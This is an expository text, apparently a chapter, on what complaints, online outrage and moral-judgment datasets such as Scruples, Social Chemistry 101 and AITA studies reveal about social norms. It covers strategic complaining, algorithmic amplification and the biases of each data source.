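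People who complain at a group's request may well mean what they say, so their complaints are some evidence that they disapprove. But these complaints are not independent reactions to a broadcast, and someone who complains after reading an alert may not have seen the programme. The number of complaints depends on the group's size and energy as well as on how objectionable the programme was. If a group has campaigned against one offence and nobody has campaigned against another, the difference in complaints would mostly reflect the campaign.

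### What a flag can express

Social media platforms make complaining easier still. Many have a "flag", a button or short menu for reporting a post to the company. In *What is a flag for?* (2016), Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie argue that flags give users a very narrow vocabulary of complaint. Someone who flags a video can usually choose a category such as violent or hateful content, but can say little about how strongly they object or why. They also cannot easily say that a video is offensive but should stay up because it documents something important.

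The company writes the categories, so a flag shows which of the company's rules a user chose to invoke. The user may have had another objection that was not listed, much as Carmita Wood's form had no place for sexual harassment. Crawford and Gillespie also point out that flagging leaves little public trace. Other users generally do not see who objected, what arguments they would have made or how the company reached its decision. On Wikipedia, by contrast, editors argue about disputed material on discussion pages that anyone can read later.

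People can also use flags tactically. In coordinated mass reporting, members of a group agree to flag the same post or account, hoping that an automated system or a hurried moderator will remove it. Their target may be a political opponent, a commercial rival or someone they dislike. A count of 500 flags therefore does not show whether a post offended 500 people separately or one organised group wanted it removed. The categories chosen for the flags would not help much, because people who want a post removed will choose whichever category they expect to work, whether or not it describes their objection.

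### Enforcing a norm out of fear

People who complain for gain, reputation or a cause usually cite a norm that somebody really holds, but those who complain out of fear may be helping to enforce a norm that most of the group would like to drop. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argue in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people who go along with an unpopular norm worry that others will doubt their sincerity, and that criticising someone who breaks the norm is a way to look sincere.

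Their first experiment asked 52 students to taste three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but cup C had vinegar added. Before giving their own ratings, participants saw those of four simulated tasters, who were presented as fellow participants. All four praised A and, on the whole, rated B even lower than C. After the participant had answered, a fifth simulated taster rated A and B the same. Participants then graded one another's ability to judge wine, either publicly or anonymously.

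Just over half of the participants conformed to some extent by rating B below A. They graded the four tasters above the dissenter when their grades were public, but below the dissenter when their grades were anonymous. Participants who had not conformed did not favour the four tasters in either condition. Only 27 people conformed, split between the two conditions, so the result needed support from a further experiment.

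In that experiment, 76 students graded a deliberately unintelligible essay that they believed a Harvard philosopher had written. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, students who graded it privately gave it 1.56 on average, while those who graded it publicly after four others had praised it gave it 2.73. Students who joined in the praise then graded a lone critic lower than they graded the other admirers when their grades were public, but about the same when their grades were private.

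Observers also believe the pretence. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the essay in a group discussion and then either given its critic a low mark or marked everyone equally. The students' guesses at that person's private opinion of the essay averaged 7.73 on ten-point scales when the person had marked the critic down and 6.31 when they had not. Someone reading a complaint file would make the same mistake if they took public criticism as a sign of conviction.

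These experiments have limits. Participants lost nothing by criticising the dissenter, and Willer and colleagues expect that people would do so less often if they had something to lose. People also seem to go along with the group only when they have some doubt about the right answer. In a pilot with 18 people, participants refused to go along when the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it. Opinions about wine and essays are also not quite norms of conduct, although snobbery about them can involve real social pressure.

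Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, used a computer simulation to explore how far such enforcement could spread when a few fanatics support a norm that the vast majority oppose. The norm does not take over if everyone can see everyone else, but if people see only their immediate neighbours, it can become established in one place and spread from there. On the estate, a few tenants who hated parties might persuade one staircase to complain about parties, and people on the next staircase might then complain too, so that nobody would suspect them of enjoying parties. The file would fill with letters against something most tenants did not mind.

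### Why an insincere complaint is still evidence

None of these studies measures what share of ordinary complaints are strategic. The Russian files come closest, but they show only how often officials thought a report was false, and a strategic report can be true. A tenant who wants revenge on a neighbour may wait until the neighbour does something wrong and then report it accurately. Of the free Russians' denunciations, 72% were not found to be false, and many of those denouncers may have had selfish reasons. As the earlier example of the rival's letter showed, a suspect motive makes a complaint weaker evidence but not worthless.

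Even a false complaint can reveal norms. Suppose that a tenant wants a neighbour's parking space and invents a loud party to get the neighbour into trouble. The tenant has to choose an accusation that the agent will take seriously, so the letter is evidence that noise counts as an offence in that building. Similarly, the Soria denouncers cited Jewish practices most often when they were under the most pressure, so their reports then gave the clearest picture of what the inquisitors forbade, though not necessarily an accurate picture of what the accused had done.

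People who complain strategically appeal to the norms of whoever receives the complaint, which the rest of the group may not share. The Soria files are therefore good evidence about the Inquisition's rules but much weaker evidence about what villagers thought wrong. They record one man, for example, swearing that none of the people burned at Aranda had been a heretic. When people can choose whom to tell, their choice may also be informative. *From Social Alignment to Social Control* (Bergemann and Wright, 2023) studied how Afghan villagers reported illegal Taliban activity in 2017 and 2018, when witnesses could go to the national police or to their own village elders. Villagers' responses depended on both their own attitudes to the Taliban and those of other people.

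Complaints made out of fear fit this argument too, but they show only what people believe others expect. Tenants who write letters against parties they privately enjoy resemble the landlords who would accept unmarried couples but thought that many others would not. If a norm is a pattern of sanctions, as Leibo and colleagues hold, the letters are part of a real norm against parties. But they mislead the agent if it is trying to learn what most tenants think one ought to do.

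Strategic complaints are also a poor guide to how much people mind different offences. Suppose tenants write 60 sincere letters about noise and 50 about litter in a year, and another 40 tenants with grudges accuse their neighbours of whatever gets the fastest response. If the letting agent acts faster on noise, the file will contain 100 letters about noise and 50 about litter. If the agent acts faster on litter, it will contain 60 about noise and 90 about litter. Either file would show that tenants object to both, but which offence drew more letters would depend on how the agent responds.

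## How does online amplification change what outrage shows?

When a tenant complains to the managing agent about a party, one person reads the complaint. If the tenant posts a video of the party instead, thousands of strangers may see it, and some will add angry comments. The number of angry posts then depends on much more than how many people disapprove. A small group of users writes most posts, and likes and shares encourage some of them to sound angrier. A ranking algorithm, the program that selects and orders the posts in each user's feed, affects which posts people see. Readers may then misjudge how angry the people who wrote the posts were.

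### A small share of users writes most posts

*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) cites earlier research finding that 10% of Twitter users wrote 80% of the posts. These users also wrote more about politics. On a residents' forum with the same split, 10 tenants out of 100 would write 80% of the posts. If those 10 hated parties and the other 90 didn't mind them, most posts could be complaints about something that 90 of the 100 tenants accept.

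Few users post openly hostile material, but people think that many do. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the public's guesses with platform data in three studies with 1,090 participants. Participants thought that about 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when the true share was 3%, according to ScienceBlog's *A Handful of Toxic Accounts Are Warping How Americans See Each Other*. These figures are only a rough guide to outrage, because a user can condemn cruelty politely, or insult someone who has broken no norm.

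It is less clear whether the most active users are also the most hostile. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news stories, found that the most active 1% of commenters posted a higher proportion of hateful comments than the next 9%, and that the gaps between more and less active users were widest in politics. But *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) found no strong link between how much people posted and how toxic their posts were on Truth Social or in conservative Reddit forums. Counting each user once would still leave out people who read but never post.

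### Likes and shares as rewards

People may express outrage partly to look trustworthy, and online they can see at once how well others receive it. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether this feedback changes what people post next.

To detect outrage in millions of tweets, the researchers first collected 26,000 tweets about five public controversies and had people label each one. A tweet counted as outrage if its author seemed to be reacting to a violation of their own morals, felt something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted them held responsible or punished. The researchers then trained a program on these labels until it was about as reliable as expert annotators. Its results correlated only weakly (0.11) with those of a program that detects negative feeling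 in general, so it was not simply detecting negative tweets.

They applied the program to the tweet histories of 7,331 users, which contained 12.7 million tweets. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court and were generally politically engaged. The others were less politically engaged and had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. The researchers compared how much outrage each user expressed on a given day with the likes and shares that the user's outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how much the user tweeted, the user's number of followers, recent levels of outrage and the feedback on other tweets.

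When feedback on outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. For example, someone who usually got 5 likes and shares, and then got 10 for an outraged tweet, would be expected to write 102 or 103 outraged tweets instead of 100. The effect is small, but it could add up over time and across many users. It was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already adjusted to what their followers liked. For negative feeling in general, the effect was smaller among the politically engaged users and absent among the others.

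Brady and colleagues also estimated how politically extreme each user's followers and followed accounts were. Users in more extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers allowed for the users' own politics, and likes and shares affected them less. The researchers think these users had already learned from their feeds that outrage was normal, so they had less to learn from likes and shares. But people who are often outraged may also choose to follow more extreme accounts, and the researchers could not rule this out from the tweet histories.

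Two experiments, each with 120 people, dealt with that problem by assigning participants to a network. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets supposedly from their new network. In one network, three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and in the other, all were neutral. Participants then chose 30 times between an outraged political tweet and a neutral one to post, trying to earn likes. On the first choice, before they had received any likes, participants in the outraged network favoured the outraged tweet by about 5 to 1, while those in the neutral network favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to 1 in the first experiment and 1.5 to 1 in the second.

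In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes in both networks, and both groups came to choose them more often. In the second, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and its members learned to choose those. People can therefore learn from likes to express either restraint or outrage, depending on the audience. Participants were choosing ready-made tweets to please strangers, so the experiments do not show that anyone became angrier. The researchers make the same point about the Twitter data, which contain expressions of outrage and not the emotion itself. Two tenants equally bothered by a party may write very different posts about it if only one has followers who enjoy anger.

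### Do moral words make posts spread?

Sharing gives some posts far more readers than others. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) reported in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* that each additional moral-emotional word (one that carries both a moral judgment and a feeling) in a tweet about a contentious subject was associated with about 20% more retweets. They called this effect "moral contagion". At that rate, a tweet with three more of these words than another would get about 73% more retweets.

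In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) got the same results as the original study when they used its data. They also analysed six other collections of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and the Brexit referendum, and found moral contagion in only two of them before controlling for other differences between tweets. They had the information to add the original study's controls in two collections. With those controls, the effect disappeared for COVID-19 but remained for tweets about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

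They also tested a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. Tweets with more of these letters were shared more in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the letter count predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did when each was the only predictor. Because a measure with no plausible effect on sharing can pass the same test, a correlation in data like these is weak evidence that moral language causes sharing.

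Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the original study, repeated it on a much larger scale (N = 849,266) in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They found that each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. When they combined 27 studies from five laboratories, the average was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. At that average, three extra words would bring about 40% more shares instead of 73%. These results answer the charge that the pattern is a fluke of a few topics, but they are correlations, so they don't establish that the wording causes the sharing. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) tested for cause in five experiments with 2,498 participants and found that moral-emotional wording made people more willing to share a message. The experiments measured what people intended to share, which may differ from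 what they do share.

The effect probably also varies with the kind of wrong. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language helped posts spread when the issue was one person's conduct. For structural problems of governance, the effect was weaker and could reverse. If this holds elsewhere, widely shared outrage will overrepresent wrongs with an obvious culprit. For example, a post about a noisy neighbour would spread further than one about the landlords and building rules responsible for thin walls.

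### What the ranking algorithm adds

Even a post that nobody shares can reach a large audience if the platform's algorithm promotes it. Most platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply, share or linger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the effects of this ranking on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated these tweets in random order.

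They judged the writers of tweets in the engagement-based feed to be angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. For political tweets the difference was 0.75. The engagement-based feed also contained more hostility towards the user's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations) and made users themselves feel angrier (0.27). The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were similar.

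The extra political anger in the engagement-based feed was not what users said they wanted. Milli and colleagues asked them whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users liked that feed's tweets very slightly more overall than the chronological feed's (0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (−0.18). These answers matter because a common objection to such audits, which *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) discusses, is that algorithms merely reflect what users have shown they like.

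Ranking by what users say they want would not produce a neutral record either. When the researchers reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. A researcher who sampled outrage from such a feed would undercount complaints from the user's opponents.

Collecting posts in chronological order may not avoid the problem. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on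 a combined index. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not move in the opposite direction.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. Users who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them after turning the algorithm off. A chronological feed is therefore still shaped by earlier algorithmic rankings. Milli and colleagues note the same limitation in their own comparison, so they may have underestimated how much the algorithm adds.

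Neither switch changed how much users disliked the opposing party, but *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found a small change. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension gave 9,386 participants either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives, one of which moved insults and moral outrage down and constructive posts up. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A ranking can evidently change how much anger people see without changing their attitudes much, so a rise in visible outrage is poor evidence that a group's norms have changed.

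The effect of a ranking also varies over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from a curated feed to a chronological one and found that this raised engagement in about a third of the months studied. A correction based on one month's data could therefore be wrong for the next.

### Readers see more anger than authors report

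Readers also tend to overestimate how outraged a writer was. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared how angry tweet authors said they were with how angry they seemed to others. *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023) describes the method. The researchers found new tweets about American politics and messaged the authors within 15 minutes to ask what they had felt while writing. They then showed the tweets to partisan observers, who each judged 30 of them. Across three studies with 333 authors and 650 observers, the observers consistently saw more outrage than the authors reported. They did not overestimate happiness in the same way.

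Authors may have played down their anger when a researcher asked about it, and furious ones may have ignored the message. Brady told Dolan that, according to early data, authors exaggerating their outrage could not fully explain the gap, but that the study was not designed to separate the authors' effect on it from the observers'. Observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more. If a developer hired such people to label angry posts, they might therefore overestimate the anger in them.

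The same project included experiments with invented feeds. Some participants saw a feed full of tweets whose outrage earlier observers had overestimated. They thought that the whole network was angrier, and that expressing outrage there was more appropriate, than the comparison group did. Neither group had any other information about the network. In *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage…"*, Carriere (2026) found that the three field studies had accidentally counted some observations twice, but the results held after he corrected the error. Like the landlords who underestimated how many others would accept an unmarried couple, readers of such feeds have a mistaken view of the injunctive norm and may act on it.

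In *Amplification of emotion on social media*, a commentary on the research, Goldenberg and Willer expect this mistake to reinforce itself. If people adjust their feelings to what they think others feel, and overestimate others' anger, they will become angrier than the group was at first. Their posts will then give later readers more reason to think that everyone is furious.

### How other people's condemnation adds to outrage

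There is some evidence that people do adjust in this way. Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, gave 102 Japanese students short descriptions of wrongs and told them that most earlier participants had thought some of the acts extremely bad and others not terribly bad. Students reported more outrage and were more willing to fine the offender when they believed that others condemned the act, even though the experimenter had told them not to conform. The effect was small, about a fourteenth as large as the effect of the acts themselves by the study's measure. It did not extend to moral disgust or to whether students would tell the offender about a dropped wallet.

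In the earlier example of two impartial neighbours, the second letter was strong evidence only if its writer had not copied the first. A stranger who sees 5,000 angry comments under the party video and then adds another has not copied them and may be sincerely angry, but part of that anger comes from the comments. Counting objections can therefore mislead, because the last thousand comments are much weaker evidence about the party than ten from people who reacted separately.

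Outrage also rises with use of the platform itself. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues questioned 252 American Twitter users five times a day for a week and received 6,218 responses. When people had used Twitter in the previous half hour, they reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage than they did at other times. The study could not show whether Twitter made people angry or angry people turned to Twitter. It also measured outrage as the sum of how angry, disgusted and repulsed people felt, and they could feel all three when no one had done wrong.

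Most of this outrage probably left no trace. Participants had tweeted or retweeted in only about 18% of the reports in which they had used Twitter, and scrolling was far more common. A collection of angry posts can therefore overstate how angry the posters were and miss much of the anger among people who only read.

### Wrongs that outrage brings to light

Amplification can also create public pressure that a complaint file cannot. The United Airlines passenger was injured, and a fellow traveller's letter about it might have gone no further than the airline's customer service. But footage of the removal went viral, and the company faced a public backlash. People with little power over a landlord or an employer, who could otherwise only gossip, may gain some if enough strangers take their side. Outrage also spurs collective action, as Brady and colleagues point out, so a platform that suppressed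 it could weaken movements against real injustices.

But the same process can punish someone far more than any of the participants intended. The psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin studied this problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When Moral Outrage Goes Viral, It Can Come Across as Bullying*, Sawaoka describes it as a dilemma in which "individually praiseworthy actions may cumulatively result in an unjust outcome". He concludes that mass shaming of individuals may not be the best way to achieve social progress, but not that people should keep quiet about wrongdoing.

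Viral outrage can also rest on factual errors. In January 2019, a video seemed to show white high school students from Covington, Kentucky, harassing a Native American man in Washington. Later footage suggested the encounter was more complicated, and several media outlets issued retractions. Someone who saw only the first wave of posts could not have told this case from the airline's.

### Why the topic is better evidence than the volume

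The tweets that Brady and colleagues used to train their program allow a rough comparison of these cases.

| Controversy | Whose tweets | Share expressing outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on transgender people in the US military | Liberals | 53% |
| Kavanaugh's confirmation after an accusation of sexual assault | Mixed | 52% |
| The Covington video | Mixed | 26% |
| Allegation that the actor Jussie Smollett staged a hate crime against himself | Conservatives | 23% |
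| United Airlines passenger injured during removal | Mixed | 20% |

A smaller share of the tweets about the injured passenger expressed outrage than of the tweets about the encounter that the media had misreported. The researchers collected the tweets to train a program, not to compare controversies, and they sampled different dates and groups, so small differences mean little. Nobody could use the percentages to rank the five acts by how wrong people thought they were, or by how well founded the accusations were.

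The topics of outrage are more informative. Even users who misjudged the Covington students were relying on a norm against harassing a stranger, just as a tenant who falsely complains about a loud party relies on a norm against noise. Amplification can multiply objections to an act, but it has little effect unless some people already expect others to find the act objectionable.

The tweets about the military ban came from liberals, so a reader who took them as the view of all Americans would mistake one side of a dispute for a shared norm. A topic's absence is also hard to interpret, since posts about structural wrongs may spread poorly and posts by people with few followers may never be noticed.

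The strength of outrage can be informative when nothing amplifies it. In another study, Konishi and colleagues had 237 students privately rate their outrage at acts drawn from a set of 30, including illegal downloading and wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. Each act got a similar number of raters, however shocking it was, and none could go viral. Average outrage at an act correlated at 0.78 with the share of Japanese citizens the students expected to condemn it. The students may have been wrong about their fellow citizens, but their outrage distinguished acts they thought were widely condemned from those they thought most people would tolerate.

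## What do the datasets of moral judgment contain?

In the study of private outrage, the researchers chose the acts and collected about the same number of ratings for each. Larger collections of moral judgments are rarely this systematic. Their makers have mostly copied verdicts from internet forums or hired crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. The best-known ones date from 2020 and 2021, when language models were much weaker than today's. Researchers still use them, and *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a growing body of work on AITA, the forum that supplied much of their material.

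### From a post to a label

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) presents a large dataset made from AITA posts. In one entry, an insurance salesperson in uniform knocked on somebody's door. The householder, who already had insurance, turned the salesperson away before they could speak and closed the door. A friend called this rude. The householder thought it had saved time for both the salesperson and themselves, and asked AITA who was right.

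A program then turned the post into an entry. It took the title and text from an archive of Reddit. People sometimes edit a post after reading the replies, so the program used a copy of the original that a bot saves in the comments, and skipped posts without one. It then searched the direct replies for the abbreviations AITA users write to give their verdicts. The shares below come from a sample of 2,500 stories.

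| Abbreviation | What it stands for | Meaning in Scruples | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other person is wrong | 54.4% |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The author is wrong | 29.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody is wrong | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody is wrong | 4.8% |
| INFO | More information needed | Undecided | 2.1% |

Seven people answered NTA and nobody gave any other verdict, so the entry has seven votes against the other person and the label OTHER. This label means that the salesperson broke a norm by knocking on the door. Some of the seven may have meant only that the householder had done nothing wrong. They could have written NAH to say so, but people don't always choose their abbreviations carefully.

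Seven votes is also a small sample. If a fifth of the forum's readers thought the householder rude, seven independent voters would still all take the householder's side about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The friend's opinion is in the story but does not count as a vote.

Scruples has 32,766 such stories and 626,714 votes, from November 2018 to April 2019. Half the stories have eight votes or fewer, while a few have thousands. Lourie and his co-authors left out deleted and very short posts, among others. They counted only direct replies, partly to keep the votes independent, but voters could still read earlier verdicts before voting.

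They kept the full count of votes for each story because they regard disagreement as a fact about the community rather than an error to remove. A dataset with only the winning labels would lose the difference between a story with five votes on each side and one with ten votes on the same side. They estimated that even a program that knew exactly how opinion divided on every story would predict the winning labels with a macro F1, a standard measure, of only about 0.7 out of 1.

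A second part of Scruples leaves out the stories. It contains 10,000 random pairs of short descriptions of acts, taken from the titles. For each pair, five crowdworkers judged which act was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The act they judged worse was itself a complaint, and they could not know how loud the toddler had been.

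### Rules written by crowdworkers

A vote on the salesperson's visit does not state a rule. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write rules down. They collected 104,000 one-line situations: 32,000 titles from a Reddit forum for confessions, 30,000 AITA titles, 30,000 sentences from simple everyday stories and 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, a worker wrote one to five "rules of thumb", as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. One rule is that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The dataset has 292,000 rules in total.

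The workers did not see the full posts, and Forbes and colleagues did not use AITA's votes. A worker who saw only the title of the salesperson story would not have known about the uniform or the insurance. The rules therefore reflect what the workers thought of when they read a short description, and they might have judged the actual case differently.

These rules include permissions, which complaint files almost never contain. One is that it's okay to ask someone not to smoke in your car. Forbes and colleagues call the rules "descriptive" because they describe what people judge to be right or wrong. The rules are therefore evidence of injunctive norms, not of what most people do.

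The dataset also keeps rules that conflict. Given a title about withdrawing a wedding invitation, workers wrote both that this is reasonable if the guest is no longer a friend and that it is tacky. Another label gives a worker's estimate of what share of people would agree with a rule, from under 1% to over 90%. These guesses about other people's opinions could be as wrong as the landlords' guesses about unmarried couples. When Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, women and people in cities guessed slightly higher levels of agreement than others did.

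Only 137 workers wrote the rules, averaging more than 2,000 each. Of them, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues set out to study English-speaking North America and do not claim that the rules hold elsewhere. They also used keywords to remove the most hateful confessions and let workers skip disturbing situations, so the dataset probably covers bad manners more than grave wrongs.

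Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, combined Social Chemistry 101 and the paired acts from Scruples with three other collections: ETHICS, Moral Stories and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The result, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.7 million judgments. They describe it as a "moral textbook" and made it to train a model called Delphi. But they reused the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged, including those of the 137 people who worked on Social Chemistry. As with the airport noise complaints, there are far fewer people than entries.

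Jiang and colleagues say they aimed only to describe people's moral judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues in response that even a representative collection could support only a description, whereas a model that gives moral verdicts cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. A collection can record that people disagree about whether withdrawing an invitation is reasonable or tacky, but a textbook usually has to give one answer.

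### Common dilemmas and condemned ones

Later studies of AITA used far more posts. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) sorted posts by topic. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues sorted posts by the kind of wrong the poster might have done. They collected 509,230 posts from April 2018 to July 2021 and kept the 369,161 that had at least five comments and met their other conditions, together with 11.3 million comments that gave a verdict.

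Three of the researchers read about 400 posts and drew up a list of dilemma types, then refined it on further posts and tested it on students. The final list has 29 types, and a post can belong to several. 1,227 online participants labelled 5,090 posts, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels to sort the rest. The model's labels had an average correlation of 0.51 with the participants' labels, slightly lower than the average of 0.58 between one participant's labels and the others'.

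For each post, Yudkin and colleagues calculated the share of verdicts that blamed the author, either alone (YTA) or along with everyone else (ESH). They gave more weight to comments with more upvotes (readers' clicks of approval), but counting every comment equally made little difference. On average, 31% of verdicts blamed the author. The table shows some of the types.

| Dilemma type | What the author may have done | Share of posts | Verdicts blaming the author |
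|---|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Done something that someone they have a relationship with disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Behavioural overreaction | Reacted too strongly | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Relational omission | Not done what that person wanted or expected | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Private emotion | Had an inappropriate feeling that nobody knew about | 12.7% | 28.1% |
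| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

The most common dilemmas concerned what people owe to those they have relationships with, but readers were most likely to condemn dishonesty. They blamed the author in 45.3% of verdicts on cheating and 43.2% of verdicts on lying, compared with 39.2% for intentional harm. Relational omissions were among the most common of the 29 types of dilemma but had the lowest rate of blame.

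Anyone who counted only condemnations could therefore get the order wrong. If 1,000 posts each received one verdict, about 57 authors would be blamed over a relational omission and 37 over judgmentalness, although readers were nearly twice as likely to blame an author for judgmentalness. But unlike the managing agent's file, AITA also includes verdicts that the author did nothing wrong, so a researcher can separate how often a type of conduct comes up from how often people condemn it.

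The share of readers who blame the author is only a rough measure of how bad they think the conduct was. An act that every reader thought slightly wrong would get 100%, while a serious act that divided readers might get 50%. Even for cheating, most verdicts did not blame the author. When Yudkin and colleagues grouped the types into broader themes, the shares were also close, at 35.7% for honesty and 33.0% for harm and offence.

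The high rate for judgmentalness surprised the researchers, who suggest that passing judgment on someone can seem self-righteous or hypocritical. If so, when a tenant scolds a neighbour, others may blame the tenant rather than the neighbour. This is another possible reason for keeping quiet about disapproval.

AITA also covers relationships that rarely produce complaints to an authority, such as those between parents and their children. The most common situations concerned family (21% of posts), followed by the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%). Yudkin and colleagues identified 41 kinds of relationship and asked other participants how close each one usually is. Dilemmas about what people owe one another were more common in close relationships, while those about rudeness, breaking social conventions in public or reporting someone to an authority were more common in distant ones.

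### Who posts on AITA, and what they leave out

Reddit's users are young (44% are between 18 and 29), so Yudkin and colleagues checked their results against a sample of 510 people chosen to match the US population. Each described an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. Another 144 people sorted the experiences into the same 29 types and judged how wrong the writer had been.

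Types of dilemma that were common on AITA were generally common in this sample too, with a correlation of 0.73. Types that AITA readers condemned more often also tended to get higher wrongness ratings (0.68). The most common type in the sample, however, was unintended harm, not relational transgression. Still, the results suggest that AITA's dilemmas are not peculiar to young people who use Reddit.

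This check could not remove the other kinds of selection on AITA, because the 510 participants, like AITA posters, chose which experiences to describe and told them from their own side. An author who omits a promise to help will seem less at fault for refusing. Authors in Scruples were cleared much more often than they were blamed. Most of them may have behaved well, or they may have told their stories in a way that made them look good. The other people involved, such as the salesperson, did not get to give their versions.

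More readers would not solve this problem either. The participants who labelled the 5,090 posts also gave their own verdicts, which had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts on Reddit. That is good evidence that people outside the forum judge the stories similarly. But both groups read the same text, so they would make the same mistake if a post's author had misled them.

People also have little reason to ask AITA about acts they know are wrong, such as robbing a neighbour, or acts they know are right, such as keeping a promise. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that extreme and clearly wrong acts may be missing, and warn that their results therefore do not show that people think dishonesty is worse than equally severe harm. The cheating described on AITA is cheating that the poster thought might be defensible. AITA is thus most informative about where people draw the line in doubtful cases,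 and provides little evidence about norms that nobody doubts.

The forum's name may affect the verdicts too, because it may lead readers to judge the author's character when they might otherwise have judged only the act. But the 144 people who judged the US sample rated wrongness directly, and the similar results suggest that the wording does not matter much.

### What moderators remove

Unlike AITA users, most people whose comments a moderator deletes did not ask to be judged. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, used such deletions to find the norms of 100 subreddits, Reddit's separate forums. From May 2016 to March 2017, they saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded automatic warnings. They also discarded replies to removed comments, since moderators sometimes delete a whole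 thread because of one offender. This left 2.8 million removed comments.

Reddit did not supply the moderators' reasons for removing comments, so Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) had to infer them in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*. They trained a program for each of 100 subreddits to predict what its moderators would remove, then ran all 100 programs on every removed comment. They took the comments that at least 85 programs predicted would be removed and grouped them by topic, and three people worked out which norm each group broke. They found eight norms that most of the subreddits seemed to share, including norms against personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse and links to pornography.

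Another of the eight was a norm against abusing or criticising moderators. Moderators who remove such comments have a stake in the decision, like the enforcers who profited from punishing. The removals show that criticising moderators gets people into trouble, but not that other members mind it. Some subreddits also removed comments that only thanked someone. Few people would think it wrong to say thank you, so these removals probably had more to do with keeping discussions short.

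Moderators miss or tolerate most comments of the kinds they are supposed to remove. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) used programs to find suspicious comments that were still online in 97 of these subreddits, then had crowdworkers check a sample. The researchers estimated that moderators had removed about 5% of the comments that broke one of the eight norms in 2016–17 and about 11% in December 2020. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar language.

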